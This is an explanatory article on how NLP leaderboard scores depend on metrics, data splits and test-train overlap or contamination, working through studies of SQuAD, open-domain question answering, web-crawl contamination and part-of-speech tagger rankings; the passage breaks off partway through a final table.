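# Benchmark scores and data splits in NLP: when one leaderboard number hides results that depend on the split

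## What a leaderboard score reports

In natural language processing (NLP), a benchmark is a set of test questions with reference answers and an agreed scoring method. Researchers run their systems on the same questions, reduce each system's results to one number, and rank the systems by that number on a leaderboard. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes AI companies that promote new models with such scores and customers who choose tools by them. Each score depends on decisions that the leaderboard leaves out, such as which questions went into the test, how the benchmark's makers divided their data, and how much credit a nearly right answer earns. Different decisions can change the scores and sometimes the ranking.

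The practice goes back to 1959, when Bill Highleyman set out many of its principles in a thesis on recognising handwritten characters and posted the dataset to other researchers. It became the norm much later. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA, the US defence research agency, had funded translation and vision projects that fell far short of their promises, and its staff needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s the agency therefore adopted the Common Task Framework, which gave researchers one concrete problem and public data for building systems, then scored the systems on data the builders had not seen. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Fred Jelinek at IBM had pushed the idea since the mid-1980s, and it took hold first in speech recognition and machine translation.

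### From one answer to one number

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) illustrates the parts of a benchmark. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) sampled 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from those articles. Each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. An item is one question with its reference answers.

A split is a division of a dataset into parts for training, development and testing. A system learns from the training part, its builders adjust settings based on its results on the development part, and the published score comes from the test part. Rajpurkar and colleagues divided the articles at random, 80% for training and 10% for each of the other parts. In version 1.1 of the dataset, which most later work uses, the training part has 87,599 items and the development part 10,570, according to *Machine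 Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016). The test part has 9,533 items, which the organisers keep private, so teams upload their programs to a platform that runs them. Everyone who reports a SQuAD score uses this division, which makes it a standard split.

A metric is a rule for scoring a system's answer against the reference answers. One SQuAD question reads "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?", and the reference answer is "within a cloud". Exact match removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", then gives 1 point if the system's answer is identical to a reference and 0 otherwise. Token-overlap F1 gives partial credit by treating both answers as bags of words and computing precision, the share of the system's words that occur in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the system's answer.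 F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| System's answer | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| within the cloud | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a cloud | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| within a cloud of ice crystals | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.57 |
| gravity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person would probably accept the first three answers. If a second annotator had written just "cloud", the answer "a cloud" would get full marks on both metrics, because the program compares each answer with every reference and keeps the best score. Accuracy, the simplest metric, suits questions with a fixed set of possible answers. If the same question came with four options, the system would get 1 for choosing the right one and 0 for any other, and accuracy would be the share of items it got right.

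The last step is an average. By the definition that Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, give, each item first gets its best F1 against any reference, and the system's F1 is the mean of these over all *N* items:

$$m_j = \max_k \, \mathrm{F1}(y_j, r_{jk}), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_N}{N}$$

where *y* with index *j* is the system's answer to item *j*, and *r* with indices *j* and *k* is the *k*-th reference answer to that item. The result is an aggregate score: one number that averages over all items, and in larger benchmarks over subsets or tasks as well.

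An average score can hide large differences between kinds of question. Rajpurkar and colleagues built a simple statistical model for SQuAD that scored 51.0 F1 (usually quoted out of 100) on the development set. Its subset score, the average over a defined part of the items, was 72.1 on questions whose answer is a date and 31.2 on those whose answer is a verb phrase. Crowdworkers' scores varied far less, at 93.9 and 82.4. The 51.0 therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as the model, and the same model would have scored higher on a test with more date questions.

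### The comparison rule

A leaderboard turns scores into an order by a rule so familiar that few people write it down. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, do. Let *G* be the data, in three parts *G*train, *G*dev and *G*test, and let *M* be a metric on which higher is better. Each team sets its system's parameters to maximise *M* on *G*train and, if it likes, tunes other settings on *G*dev. Then, for two systems *S*₁ and *S*₂:

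$$\text{prefer } S_1 \text{ to } S_2 \text{ if and only if } M(G_{test}, S_1) > M(G_{test}, S_2)$$

A leaderboard ranks the system with the higher score first, however small the lead. On SQuAD, XLNet has an F1 of 95.1 and its variant XLNet-123 has 94.9, so XLNet ranks higher. Gorman and Bedrick formalised this rule to object to it, since a ranking that holds on one fixed split of the data may not hold on another.

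Because every system was scored by the same rule on a fixed test set, anyone could compare a new system with every earlier one by running a scoring program, without hiring judges or rebuilding a rival's software. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) is otherwise critical of leaderboards, but grants that they drive development through competition with little human effort. Because most benchmarks are public, outsiders can also check a reported result, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out.

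The shared target attracted researchers. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records an F1 score of 67.75 on SQuAD 1.1 in August 2016 and, 25 months later, a score above the human level of 91.22.

That human level deserves some suspicion because it also depends on how it was measured. Rajpurkar and colleagues first measured human performance on the test part at 86.8 F1, or 77.0 by exact match, by treating one crowdworker's answer as the prediction and the rest as references. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Miller and colleagues later practised on 500 training questions, checking their answers against the references, then answered about 1,000 of the development questions and reached 95.1. Whether a system scoring 92 in 2018 had "passed humans" therefore depends on which humans it is compared with and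 how well they knew the expected form of the answers.

### Three readings of the same score

Taken literally, a score of 90 on SQuAD describes how a system did on 9,533 particular questions, and that reading requires no assumptions about other questions. Most readers want to know how the system would do on new questions of the same kind. Someone who plans to use it on customer emails or court filings also needs to know how it would do on text from another source.

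*New Report*, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider range of similar questions. The two estimates can be almost the same, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's makers could have picked different questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

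Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for generalizing from these items to new ones of the same kind. The test items must be independent of the system, so nobody can have used them to build it. They must also be drawn independently from a single population, and there must be enough of them. With 10,000 items, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way.

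The population is hard to define, since "questions of the same kind" covers fewer questions than the phrase suggests. Rajpurkar and colleagues drew SQuAD's articles from the 10,000 highest-ranked in English Wikipedia and asked crowdworkers to spend about four minutes on each paragraph. Read this way, a SQuAD score estimates performance on questions that such workers would write, in such conditions, about such articles.

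Those three conditions don't cover text from another source. For that, Freiesleben and Zezulka require evidence that performance holds up across the other datasets in question, which can only come from testing on them. A difference in kind between the data a system was built on and the data it is tested on is called a distribution shift. Broader claims, such as that a system "can read", need a further argument, which leaderboards rarely include, that the questions, the data and the metric capture what reading is.

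### Splitting the gap between an old test and a new one

The three readings come apart when someone writes a fresh test and the scores drop. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, set out a way to account for the drop. Let *S* be the old test items and *D* the population they came from, and let *S*′ and *D*′ be the new items and their population. Write *E* for a system's error, which for accuracy is the share of wrong answers. Then

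$$E(S) - E(S') = [E(S) - E(D)] + [E(D) - E(D')] + [E(D') - E(S')]$$

The brackets are, from left to right, the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap and the sampling gap. The equation always holds because the middle terms cancel. It is useful because each gap has a different cause.

The adaptivity gap is the difference between a system's error on the old test items, *S*, and its error on the population they were drawn from, *D*. If the system were developed independently of *S*, the gap would be due only to chance. But researchers keep the design choices that did well on the test, so after enough rounds the error on *S* may understate the error on *D*. This is called adaptive overfitting.

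The distribution gap is the difference in error between the two populations. It can be large even when the makers of the new test copy the old procedure, because small data-cleaning choices can make items easier or harder. The sampling gap comes from chance in which items are drawn for the new test. Recht and colleagues call it the generalization gap, and it shrinks as the new test grows.

They studied image recognition, rebuilding the test set of ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the steps used to make the original. The model that scored highest on the old images got 82.9% of them right and 72.2% of the new ones, so the left-hand side of the equation, the difference in error rates, is 17.1 − 27.8, or −10.7 points. The new set had 10,000 images, so chance in which images were drawn accounts for about one point at most. The other ten or so points must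 come from the first two brackets, and no one can measure those separately for a single model, because the errors on *D* and *D*′ are unknown.

Recht and colleagues got around this by testing many models from different years. Later models had gone through more rounds of selection on the old images, so adaptive overfitting should have made them lose more accuracy on the new ones. Instead, a model one point better on the old test was about 1.1 points better on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. They also recovered the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. Both results suggest that the distribution gap explains the drop. The argument is indirect and assumes that later models had adapted more, but it is hard to see how heavy overfitting could have produced that pattern. Miller and colleagues applied the same equation to SQuAD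 and also found no evidence of adaptive overfitting.

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, concludes from the ImageNet years that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, but scores do not. Readers of a leaderboard from that period could therefore rely more on the order of the models than on their scores when predicting results on another dataset.

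### What a split means for a large language model

All of this assumes that each system learned from the benchmark's own training part, but large language models seldom do. Their makers train them on huge web crawls, often in proprietary mixtures, and evaluators then give them the test questions directly. The training part, if the benchmark has one, goes unused or supplies a few worked examples for the prompt. In the comparison rule, each system therefore has different training data in place of *G*train, and outsiders usually cannot inspect it.

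One response is to restore the training step that direct testing omits. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports an experiment in which 61 language models received the same additional training on task data before being tested on 24 benchmark datasets. Under direct testing, model rankings differed greatly between benchmarks, even those that covered similar tasks. After the shared training, the rankings agreed. However, the scores then describe retrained models, which may not be the ones customers can buy.

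In most reports on language models, though, "split" now means one of two other divisions. It can mean a subset of the items, and scores on different subsets are not interchangeable. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of an earlier set of programming tasks that tried to leave out those no system could have completed. "Split" can also mean the division between public items, which anyone can download, and hidden ones. SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks, keeps its test data private behind an evaluation server, much as SQuAD does.

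Keeping test items hidden is harder when the model is also secret, because running the test normally sends the questions to the company that owns the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial of private benchmarks on proprietary models inside cryptographically secure environments. NIST (2026) has opened a voluntary testing programme that uses data it keeps sequestered.

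The main worry with public items is that the questions, the answers or discussions of them may be in the web text a model learned from. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) gave training leakage and flawed tests as the two reasons for dropping the benchmark. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a model trained on such text to a student who, in some cases, has received the complete set of questions before the exam.

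In the equation above, exposure belongs in the first bracket with adaptive overfitting, because both lower the error on the old items without lowering it on the population. Recht and colleagues mention training on the test set as the extreme case of adaptivity. The reassuring results from ImageNet and SQuAD concern a milder case, in which people tuned systems against a test set but, with few exceptions, did not train them on it. Those results therefore don't apply to a model that may have trained on the test set.

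## Checking whether test questions repeat the training data

Overlap is the presence of test questions or answers, exact or paraphrased, in the training data. It can occur even if a model never trains on a web crawl, because a benchmark's own training set may contain paraphrases of its test questions. Splitting items at random makes overlap likely when many people ask the same thing. For example, two users may type nearly the same query into a search engine, and one version ends up in the training set and the other in the test set.

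Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured how often test questions repeat the training data. In open-domain question answering, a system gets a factual question with no accompanying passage and has to look up or recall the answer. They examined Natural Questions, which pairs search-engine queries with short answers from Wikipedia; TriviaQA, which takes its questions from trivia websites; and WebQuestions, which pairs search-engine queries with entries in the Freebase database. All three datasets had standard splits drawn at random, and none contained exact duplicate questions.

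### The procedure

A program alone can find repeated answers. It normalises every reference answer by SQuAD's exact-match rules, then flags a test item if any of its reference answers is identical to one in the training data.

People have to identify repeated questions, because rules and automatic paraphrase detectors miss some repeats and wrongly flag others. Lewis and colleagues drew 1,000 test items at random from each dataset. For each item, a program listed the training questions that shared a reference answer with it, or where one reference answer contained the other. If more than 50 training questions qualified, the program kept the 50 that shared the most words with the test question. If none did, the item counted as having no repeated question. Three expert annotators read the lists and marked any training question that paraphrased the test question and had the same answer. Two annotators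 both judged 100 of the items and agreed 93% of the time, for a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.85.

| Dataset | Test items | Answer also in training | Question also in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | 2,032 | 57.9% | 27.5% |

TriviaQA has the most test answers that also appear in the training data, partly because each question has more chances to match. It accepts 13.7 reference answers per question on average, compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions.

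Lewis and colleagues inspected 100 test questions paired with matching training questions. In 81 pairs, the wording differed by a word or two, as in "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Matching another 14 took some skill at recognising paraphrases, and matching the last five took real inference. In one of those five, both questions ask for the island where St Aidan lived, but only the training question adds that a folk-rock band shares the island's name. A few of the annotators' matches look generous. For example, they paired a WebQuestions item about the last time the Mets won the World Series with a training question about when the Mets won the pennant, although a team can win the pennant and lose the World Series.

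The two searches sort the items into three subsets. In the question-overlap subset, a paraphrase of the test question appears in training, so a system can succeed by memorizing the training example. In the answer-overlap-only subset, the question is new but its answer appears in training, so a system could in principle choose from the training answers. In the no-overlap subset, the answer does not appear in training.

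### What happens to the scores

Lewis and colleagues got most of the predictions from the developers of published systems, so they could score each subset without rerunning those systems. DPR finds passages in Wikipedia and extracts an answer from them. RAG finds passages and writes an answer, and its developers trained both steps together. FiD, then the state of the art, reads 100 passages at once. T5-11B and the smaller BART are "closed-book" models, which answer using only what is stored in their parameters.

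Lewis and colleagues added two systems that do no question answering in the usual sense. Each finds the training question most similar to the test question and returns its answer. One measures similarity by shared words, weighting rare words more heavily, and the other compares numerical vectors that DPR's retriever computes for each question. These are the exact-match scores on Natural Questions:

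| System | All items | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Lookup by vectors | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup by words | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

The aggregate score is an average of the three subset scores, weighted by the size of each subset. The question-overlap subset holds 32.5% of the items. Subtracting that from the 63.6% with a repeated answer leaves 31.1% for answer overlap only, and the remaining 36.4% have no overlap. For FiD:

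$$0.325 \times 71.3 + 0.311 \times 48.3 + 0.364 \times 34.5 = 23.2 + 15.0 + 12.6 = 50.8$$

The published figure is 51.4. The same sum comes out below the published score for every system in the table, by up to 2.5 points, so the 1,000 annotated questions probably contained slightly fewer repeats than the full test set. With a sample of that size, the 32.5% could easily be off by three points, which is enough to explain FiD's gap.

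Repeated questions make up a third of the items but account for 46% of FiD's points and about 86% of BART's. The vector lookup scores about the same as BART overall (26.7 to 26.5) and beats it on TriviaQA (28.9 to 26.7). It scores zero on the no-overlap subset because it can only return answers from the training data. BART could in principle produce new answers, but it scores 0.8 on that subset.

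The ranking of the systems also depends on the subset. T5-11B is the best of the seven on repeated questions but fourth overall. On WebQuestions it scores 44.7 overall to DPR's 42.4, but the two are nearly equal on the no-overlap subset, at 22.0 and 22.2.

The no-overlap subset has rarer answers, because countries, numbers and famous people come up so often as answers that most of them appear somewhere in training. Its questions are probably harder anyway, and some of FiD's drop to 34.5 would remain even if no training question had repeated a test question. The score therefore doesn't measure FiD's ability with only the memorised answers removed.

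### What the check costs and misses

Annotators read up to 50 candidate questions for each of 3,000 test items, and most of the test items still have no label. The candidate lists also depend on the answers, so the check misses a repeated question if its recorded answer takes a quite different form in the training and test data. Lewis and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound for this reason. They also left the development data out of the comparison, but T5-11B had trained on it, so that model may have seen some test questions that the check counts as new. More importantly, the check covers only the benchmark's own training data, not the large general text collections that BART and T5 learned from before they saw any of these datasets.

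The measured rate also depends on what counts as a paraphrase. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, examined ELI5, a dataset of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Its makers had already tried to remove repeated questions by comparing their words. Krishna and colleagues took 300 questions from the validation (or development) part, retrieved the seven most similar training questions for each, and had three crowdworkers rate every pair as unrelated, on a similar topic, or approximately the same question. By majority vote, 81% of the validation questions had at least one near-equivalent in training. The labels cost about $250, at four cents a rating. An automatic paraphrase classifier found repeats for only 46% of the same questions, because it often missed pairs with different wording or sentence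 structure.

The crowdworkers' agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.29. *CREPE* (2022) reports a recheck of 104 ELI5 validation questions against their seven closest training questions, using the same retrieval system and a stricter four-point scale. Under that scale, 23.1% had a paraphrase in training. Another 31.7% had a counterpart with a similar intention but a different literal meaning or a different assumption. For example, one validation question assumes that transfused red blood cells carry DNA, and its closest training question does not. The strict definition suits counting duplicates, while the loose one may be a better guide to whether a training answer could help.

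A high overlap rate doesn't guarantee an inflated score either. Krishna and colleagues scored their own system separately on questions with and without a near-equivalent in training, using ROUGE-L, which rewards an answer for sharing a long sequence of words, in the same order, with a reference. The system scored 24.3 on the repeated questions and 24.8 on the others, although the second group had only 53 questions. Copying the longest answer from the seven retrieved training questions scored 18.5 on the test part, higher than two published systems, which scored 17.4 and 14.1. But a training answer picked at random scored 15.5, so much of the problem lies in the metric. Krishna and colleagues advise dividing the whole pool of questions again, since deleting the repeats would leave too few items. They also suggest keeping entire topics out of training, a form of the grouped split covered in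 the next section.

### When the training data are a web crawl

Researchers usually call it contamination when test items appear in the web text used to train a large language model. Because that text is seldom public, one approach is to search public collections that resemble it. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an index for finding any exact string in 46 terabytes of web text. They split each test item into overlapping 50-character strings and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of those strings occurred somewhere in the collection. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web collection, 27.7% of the questions sampled from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, were dirty. Developers have used MMLU to test almost every new model of recent years.

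SQuAD had the highest rate in that collection, at 40.1%, but a match there is weak evidence that a model has seen the questions. For reading-comprehension datasets, Xu and colleagues searched for the passages rather than the questions, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. Among all the dirty items in DCLM-baseline, a language model judge found the question and the correct answer together, as in the benchmark, in 82.6% of cases, and the question without its answer in 10.9%.

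Test items appear on the web because some benchmark makers took their questions from websites, quiz sites copy from benchmarks, and papers and blog posts print items as examples. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had no dirty items in the two older collections but 2.0% in a 2025 crawl, so a clean result can go out of date.

Exact search misses small changes of wording. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) present a search program that also accepts similar words, insertions and deletions. They used it to look for 2,564 items from seven benchmarks in 1.4 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks) of web text. Exact matching flagged 338 items. The looser search flagged 36 more, and a manual check confirmed 29 of them. Eighteen were near-copies, and 11 had the same template with different numbers. One of these 11 asks for the larger of two numbers whose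 sum is 25 and whose difference is 11, and the web text has the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by its solution. The few extra finds are mildly reassuring about exact search, but the looser program compares word by word, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States" or detect a full paraphrase.

A developer who has the training text can also compute subset scores, much as Lewis and colleagues did. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes matching test questions against all of the model's training text, then scoring clean and contaminated items separately. Exposure may have slightly raised the score of the larger of its two models on DROP, a reading-comprehension test that requires counting and arithmetic, but that model still scored 81.1 on the 5,904 items with no matching text.

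### Evidence from the model itself

Outsiders can usually access only the model, not its training data. Some tests check whether the model assigns test items a suspiciously high probability, but *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), summarizing earlier evaluations, warns that such signals can be weak in modern models and sensitive to small changes in wording. Another test relies on the order of questions in a benchmark file being arbitrary. A model that assigns the published order a higher probability than shuffled orders has almost certainly seen the file. *Excess Separability* (2026) rates this as the most statistically careful method of its type, but notes that it cannot detect items that appeared in the training data individually or as paraphrases.

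*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests four base models more directly. Base models have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. Evaluators normally show a base model a few solved examples and a test question, then cut off the output after the answer. The researchers instead let the models keep writing and compared any further questions the models wrote with the rest of the test set. They counted a match only if the question, its options or passage, and the reference answer were all the same, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

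Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, in one case reproducing the original's misspelling "examble". It also wrote out 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. With every leaked item marked wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

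The recomputed scores are too low to use as estimates of ability. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.7, but it could presumably have solved some of those problems without having seen them. The probe can also miss leaks. None of the four models wrote out more than 0.3% of TriviaQA, but a model may remember an answer without being able to recite the question. All four appeared to reproduce 13 or 14% of WinoGrande, but the researchers don't count those matches as leaks because the sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can guess the other.

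### Comparing seen and unseen versions

Finding test questions in the training data doesn't show how much they raised a score. The most direct way to measure that is to control what a model trains on. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on clean text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, accuracy stayed close to that of the clean models. At about 100 copies, it rose sharply to near its maximum. The researchers then tested the models on reworded problems and on problems with the original wording but different numbers. On both versions, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less, no better than that of models that had never seen the test.

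So the gains came entirely from recitation, at least in models of this size, which can't solve competition problems. A stronger model would solve some items, so its score would reflect both recitation and problem solving. The amount of repeated test data was also very large. The test part has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text and a fifth of the smallest model's.

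*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) used larger models and smaller doses. Test items, including some from MMLU, were randomly assigned to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, with all inserted material making up at most 0.08% of the text. Random assignment addresses the weakness in comparing Lewis and colleagues' subsets, because the seen and unseen items then differ only by chance. The effect depended on how often an item appeared relative to the size of the whole collection, so the same number of copies had less effect in a larger one. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which 10,000 questions stayed out of training and others appeared 4, 12, 36 or 144 times. The effect grew with repetition and could fade with further training. Oddly, after that further training, it was still significant for questions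 that had appeared 4 times but not for those that had appeared 12 or 36 times. The researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed systematically, which is the same problem as with Lewis and colleagues' subsets.

Only the company that makes a commercial model can run such experiments on it, so outside evaluators reword the test questions and check whether scores drop. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, six models lost 7.0 points on average when 100 MMLU questions were reworded to refer to their topic indirectly. The drop was largest in law and ethics, at 19.8 points each, but the 100 questions covered six subjects, so each of those figures is based on few questions.

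A lower score on reworded questions is a reason to look further, but it doesn't by itself prove memorisation, because the new wording may be harder. *RePro* (2026) compares MATH problems with rewritten versions whose answers had passed a proof check, so faulty rewrites can't explain much of the difference. Many models lost accuracy, especially smaller ones, and Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest level. Some models gained, often because the rewrite stated the conditions more clearly or relied less on a diagram.

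Changing a question so that its old answer becomes wrong is a clearer test. *LastingBench* (2025) rewrote questions to contradict the originals and left the accompanying passages unchanged. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, still gave the original answer to 40% of the altered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The obvious explanation is that the model had memorized the answers, though a model that ignores details of the question and picks the most prominent name in the passage would behave the same way.

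A system that can search the web during a test may find the questions and answers online, even if its training data contain neither. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal only the benchmark's name or question numbers, pages that contain the question, and pages that also give the answer, which the agent can copy. Evaluators of such systems therefore need to check the logs of search results and opened pages.

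## Choosing how to divide the data

Someone who finds repeated questions in a benchmark can delete them or divide the data again. Researchers use four main kinds of split, and the same systems can score differently under each and sometimes rank in a different order.

A standard split of a newspaper corpus assigns fixed sections of the paper to training and testing, which keeps new scores comparable with old ones. A random re-split shuffles the sentences and draws a new test set. Repeating it many times shows whether one system beats another regularly or only on one particular test set. A grouped split keeps related items together, for instance by putting all the sentences of an article in either training or test. It suits systems that will be run on unseen articles. A hard split deliberately makes test items differ from training items, for instance by training a system on short sentences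 and testing it only on long ones. It can expose weaknesses that the other splits hide.

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a literature review, concludes that the right choice of split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for predictions from tabular data, gives the example of two people with the same payment records. Alice looks for fraud among past payments, so a random split suits her, because the payments she must check come from the same period as those her model learned from. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he needs to train on earlier payments and test on later ones. A random split would let his model learn from payments made after the ones it is tested on.

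### Six taggers and twenty random splits

Gorman and Bedrick wrote down the comparison rule behind leaderboards and tested it on part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. They used the *Wall Street Journal* articles in the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with hand-made grammatical labels. The standard split, which dates from 2002, uses sections 0 to 18 for training, 19 to 21 for development and 22 to 24 for testing. The test part has 5,462 sentences and 129,654 tokens.

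Gorman and Bedrick chose nine taggers from 2000 to 2018, each of which had the best reported score when it came out. Three would not compile or crashed when run. The other six scored within about 0.2 points of their published results on the standard split and ranked in the published order. Gorman and Bedrick also ran these six on OntoNotes, which includes a large part of the same newspaper text with new labels from a single experienced annotator.

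Next, they shuffled the sentences, divided them 80/10/10, and trained and tested all six taggers again, repeating this twenty times for each dataset. They compared each neighbouring pair in the ranking using McNemar's test, which looks only at the words that one tagger got right and the other got wrong. Running twenty tests makes it more likely that at least one will show a false difference by chance, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. The last two columns below give the number of random splits, out of 20, in which a tagger was significantly better than the one above it.

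| Tagger | Standard split, Penn Treebank (%) | Standard split, OntoNotes (%) | Better than the one above, Penn Treebank | Better than the one above, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TnT (2000) | 96.46 | 96.22 | – | – |
| Collins (2002) | 97.14 | 96.79 | 20 | 20 |
| LAPOS (2011) | 97.22 | 97.09 | 20 | 7 |
| Stanford (2011) | 97.35 | 97.14 | 1 | 0 |
| NLP4J (2016) | 97.42 | 97.42 | 19 | 20 |
| Flair (2018) | 97.74 | 97.90 | 20 | 20 |

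Most of the ranking held, except for the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS. That lead was significant on the Penn Treebank's standard split but in only one of the 20 random splits. On OntoNotes it was never significant, and Stanford scored lower than LAPOS in 14 of the 20 random splits.

That lead was 0.13 points on the standard split, or about 170 words. NLP4J led Stanford by only 0.07 points there, but its lead held up in 19 of 20 random splits. The size of a lead on the standard split was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would hold up on random splits.

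Gorman and Bedrick suspect that the field had overfitted to the standard split, because researchers seldom publish a tagger that fails to beat the record on sections 22 to 24. Their experiment can't distinguish that explanation from luck in which articles fell into those sections. Either way, a reader who relied on the 2011 ranking would have had weak grounds for preferring the Stanford tagger.

The random splits also raised the scores slightly, which Gorman and Bedrick attribute to shuffling single sentences. The standard split keeps each article whole, and in it the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training article and once in the test part. After shuffling, the training part will often contain sentences from the same article as a test sentence about asbestos, including its rare words. This probably matters little when comparing two taggers, since both get the same help, but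 it inflates estimates of how well either would do on new articles.

A significance test that finds no difference between two taggers also can't show whether they are equally good or the test had too little data. Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better*, compared the same six taggers on the same two datasets with a method that can. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part once, and repeated it twenty times with fresh shuffles, giving 200 scores per tagger on each dataset. A Bayesian model then used the differences between taggers to estimate three probabilities for a new dataset of the same kind: that the first tagger is better, that the second is better, or that they are practically equivalent, meaning within about 0.2 points of each other. Krymolowski had made an early case for reporting a distribution of scores in *Using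 the Distribution of Performance for Studying Statistical NLP Systems and Corpora*, which proposed that researchers resample the training data and publish the distribution of results.

LAPOS and Stanford were practically equivalent with a probability of 82%. For Collins and LAPOS, the probability was 62%, even though LAPOS had significantly outperformed Collins on all 20 random splits of the Penn Treebank, because a reliable difference can still be too small to matter. The order also changed with the metric. On words absent from the training data, Stanford beat LAPOS with a probability of 77%, so a user whose texts are full of new names might reasonably pick Stanford, even though the overall score did not separate the two.

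These probabilities hold only if the datasets represent the wider population, as Szymański and Gorman acknowledge. They used two datasets, and one relabels much of the other's text. The 0.2-point threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. They took it from the width of the earlier confidence intervals and recommend that others base it on how much human annotators disagree, or on how large an error a later processing step can tolerate.

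### Random splits against new text

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, accept that a single standard split is unreliable but consider random splits no better. They argue that users care about performance on new text, and that a randomly chosen test set resembles the training set too closely to predict that performance. To check this, they took seven tasks and found a new sample for each from a similar source, such as Xinhua news agency articles for a tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, or tweets from the day after the training tweets.

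They compared these new samples with several ways of splitting the original data. One hard split put the longest sentences, about 10% of the data, in the test set. Another was meant to maximise the Wasserstein distance between the training and test sets, which measures how far the items of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. Finding the most distant split exactly would take too much computation, so they built the test set from a randomly chosen item and its nearest neighbours, which form one tight cluster. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

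Since the test parts differ in difficulty, they reported how much of a baseline's error each system removed:

$$r = \frac{p_s - p_b}{1 - p_b}$$

where *p* with index *s* is the system's score and *p* with index *b* is the score of random guessing. If guessing gets 50% and the system gets 90%, *r* is 0.8. For headlines the baseline was instead a copy of the input sentence. Translation quality has a different measure, the root mean squared error, on which lower is better.

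| Task | Standard | Random | Longest sentences | Wasserstein | New text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word classification | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
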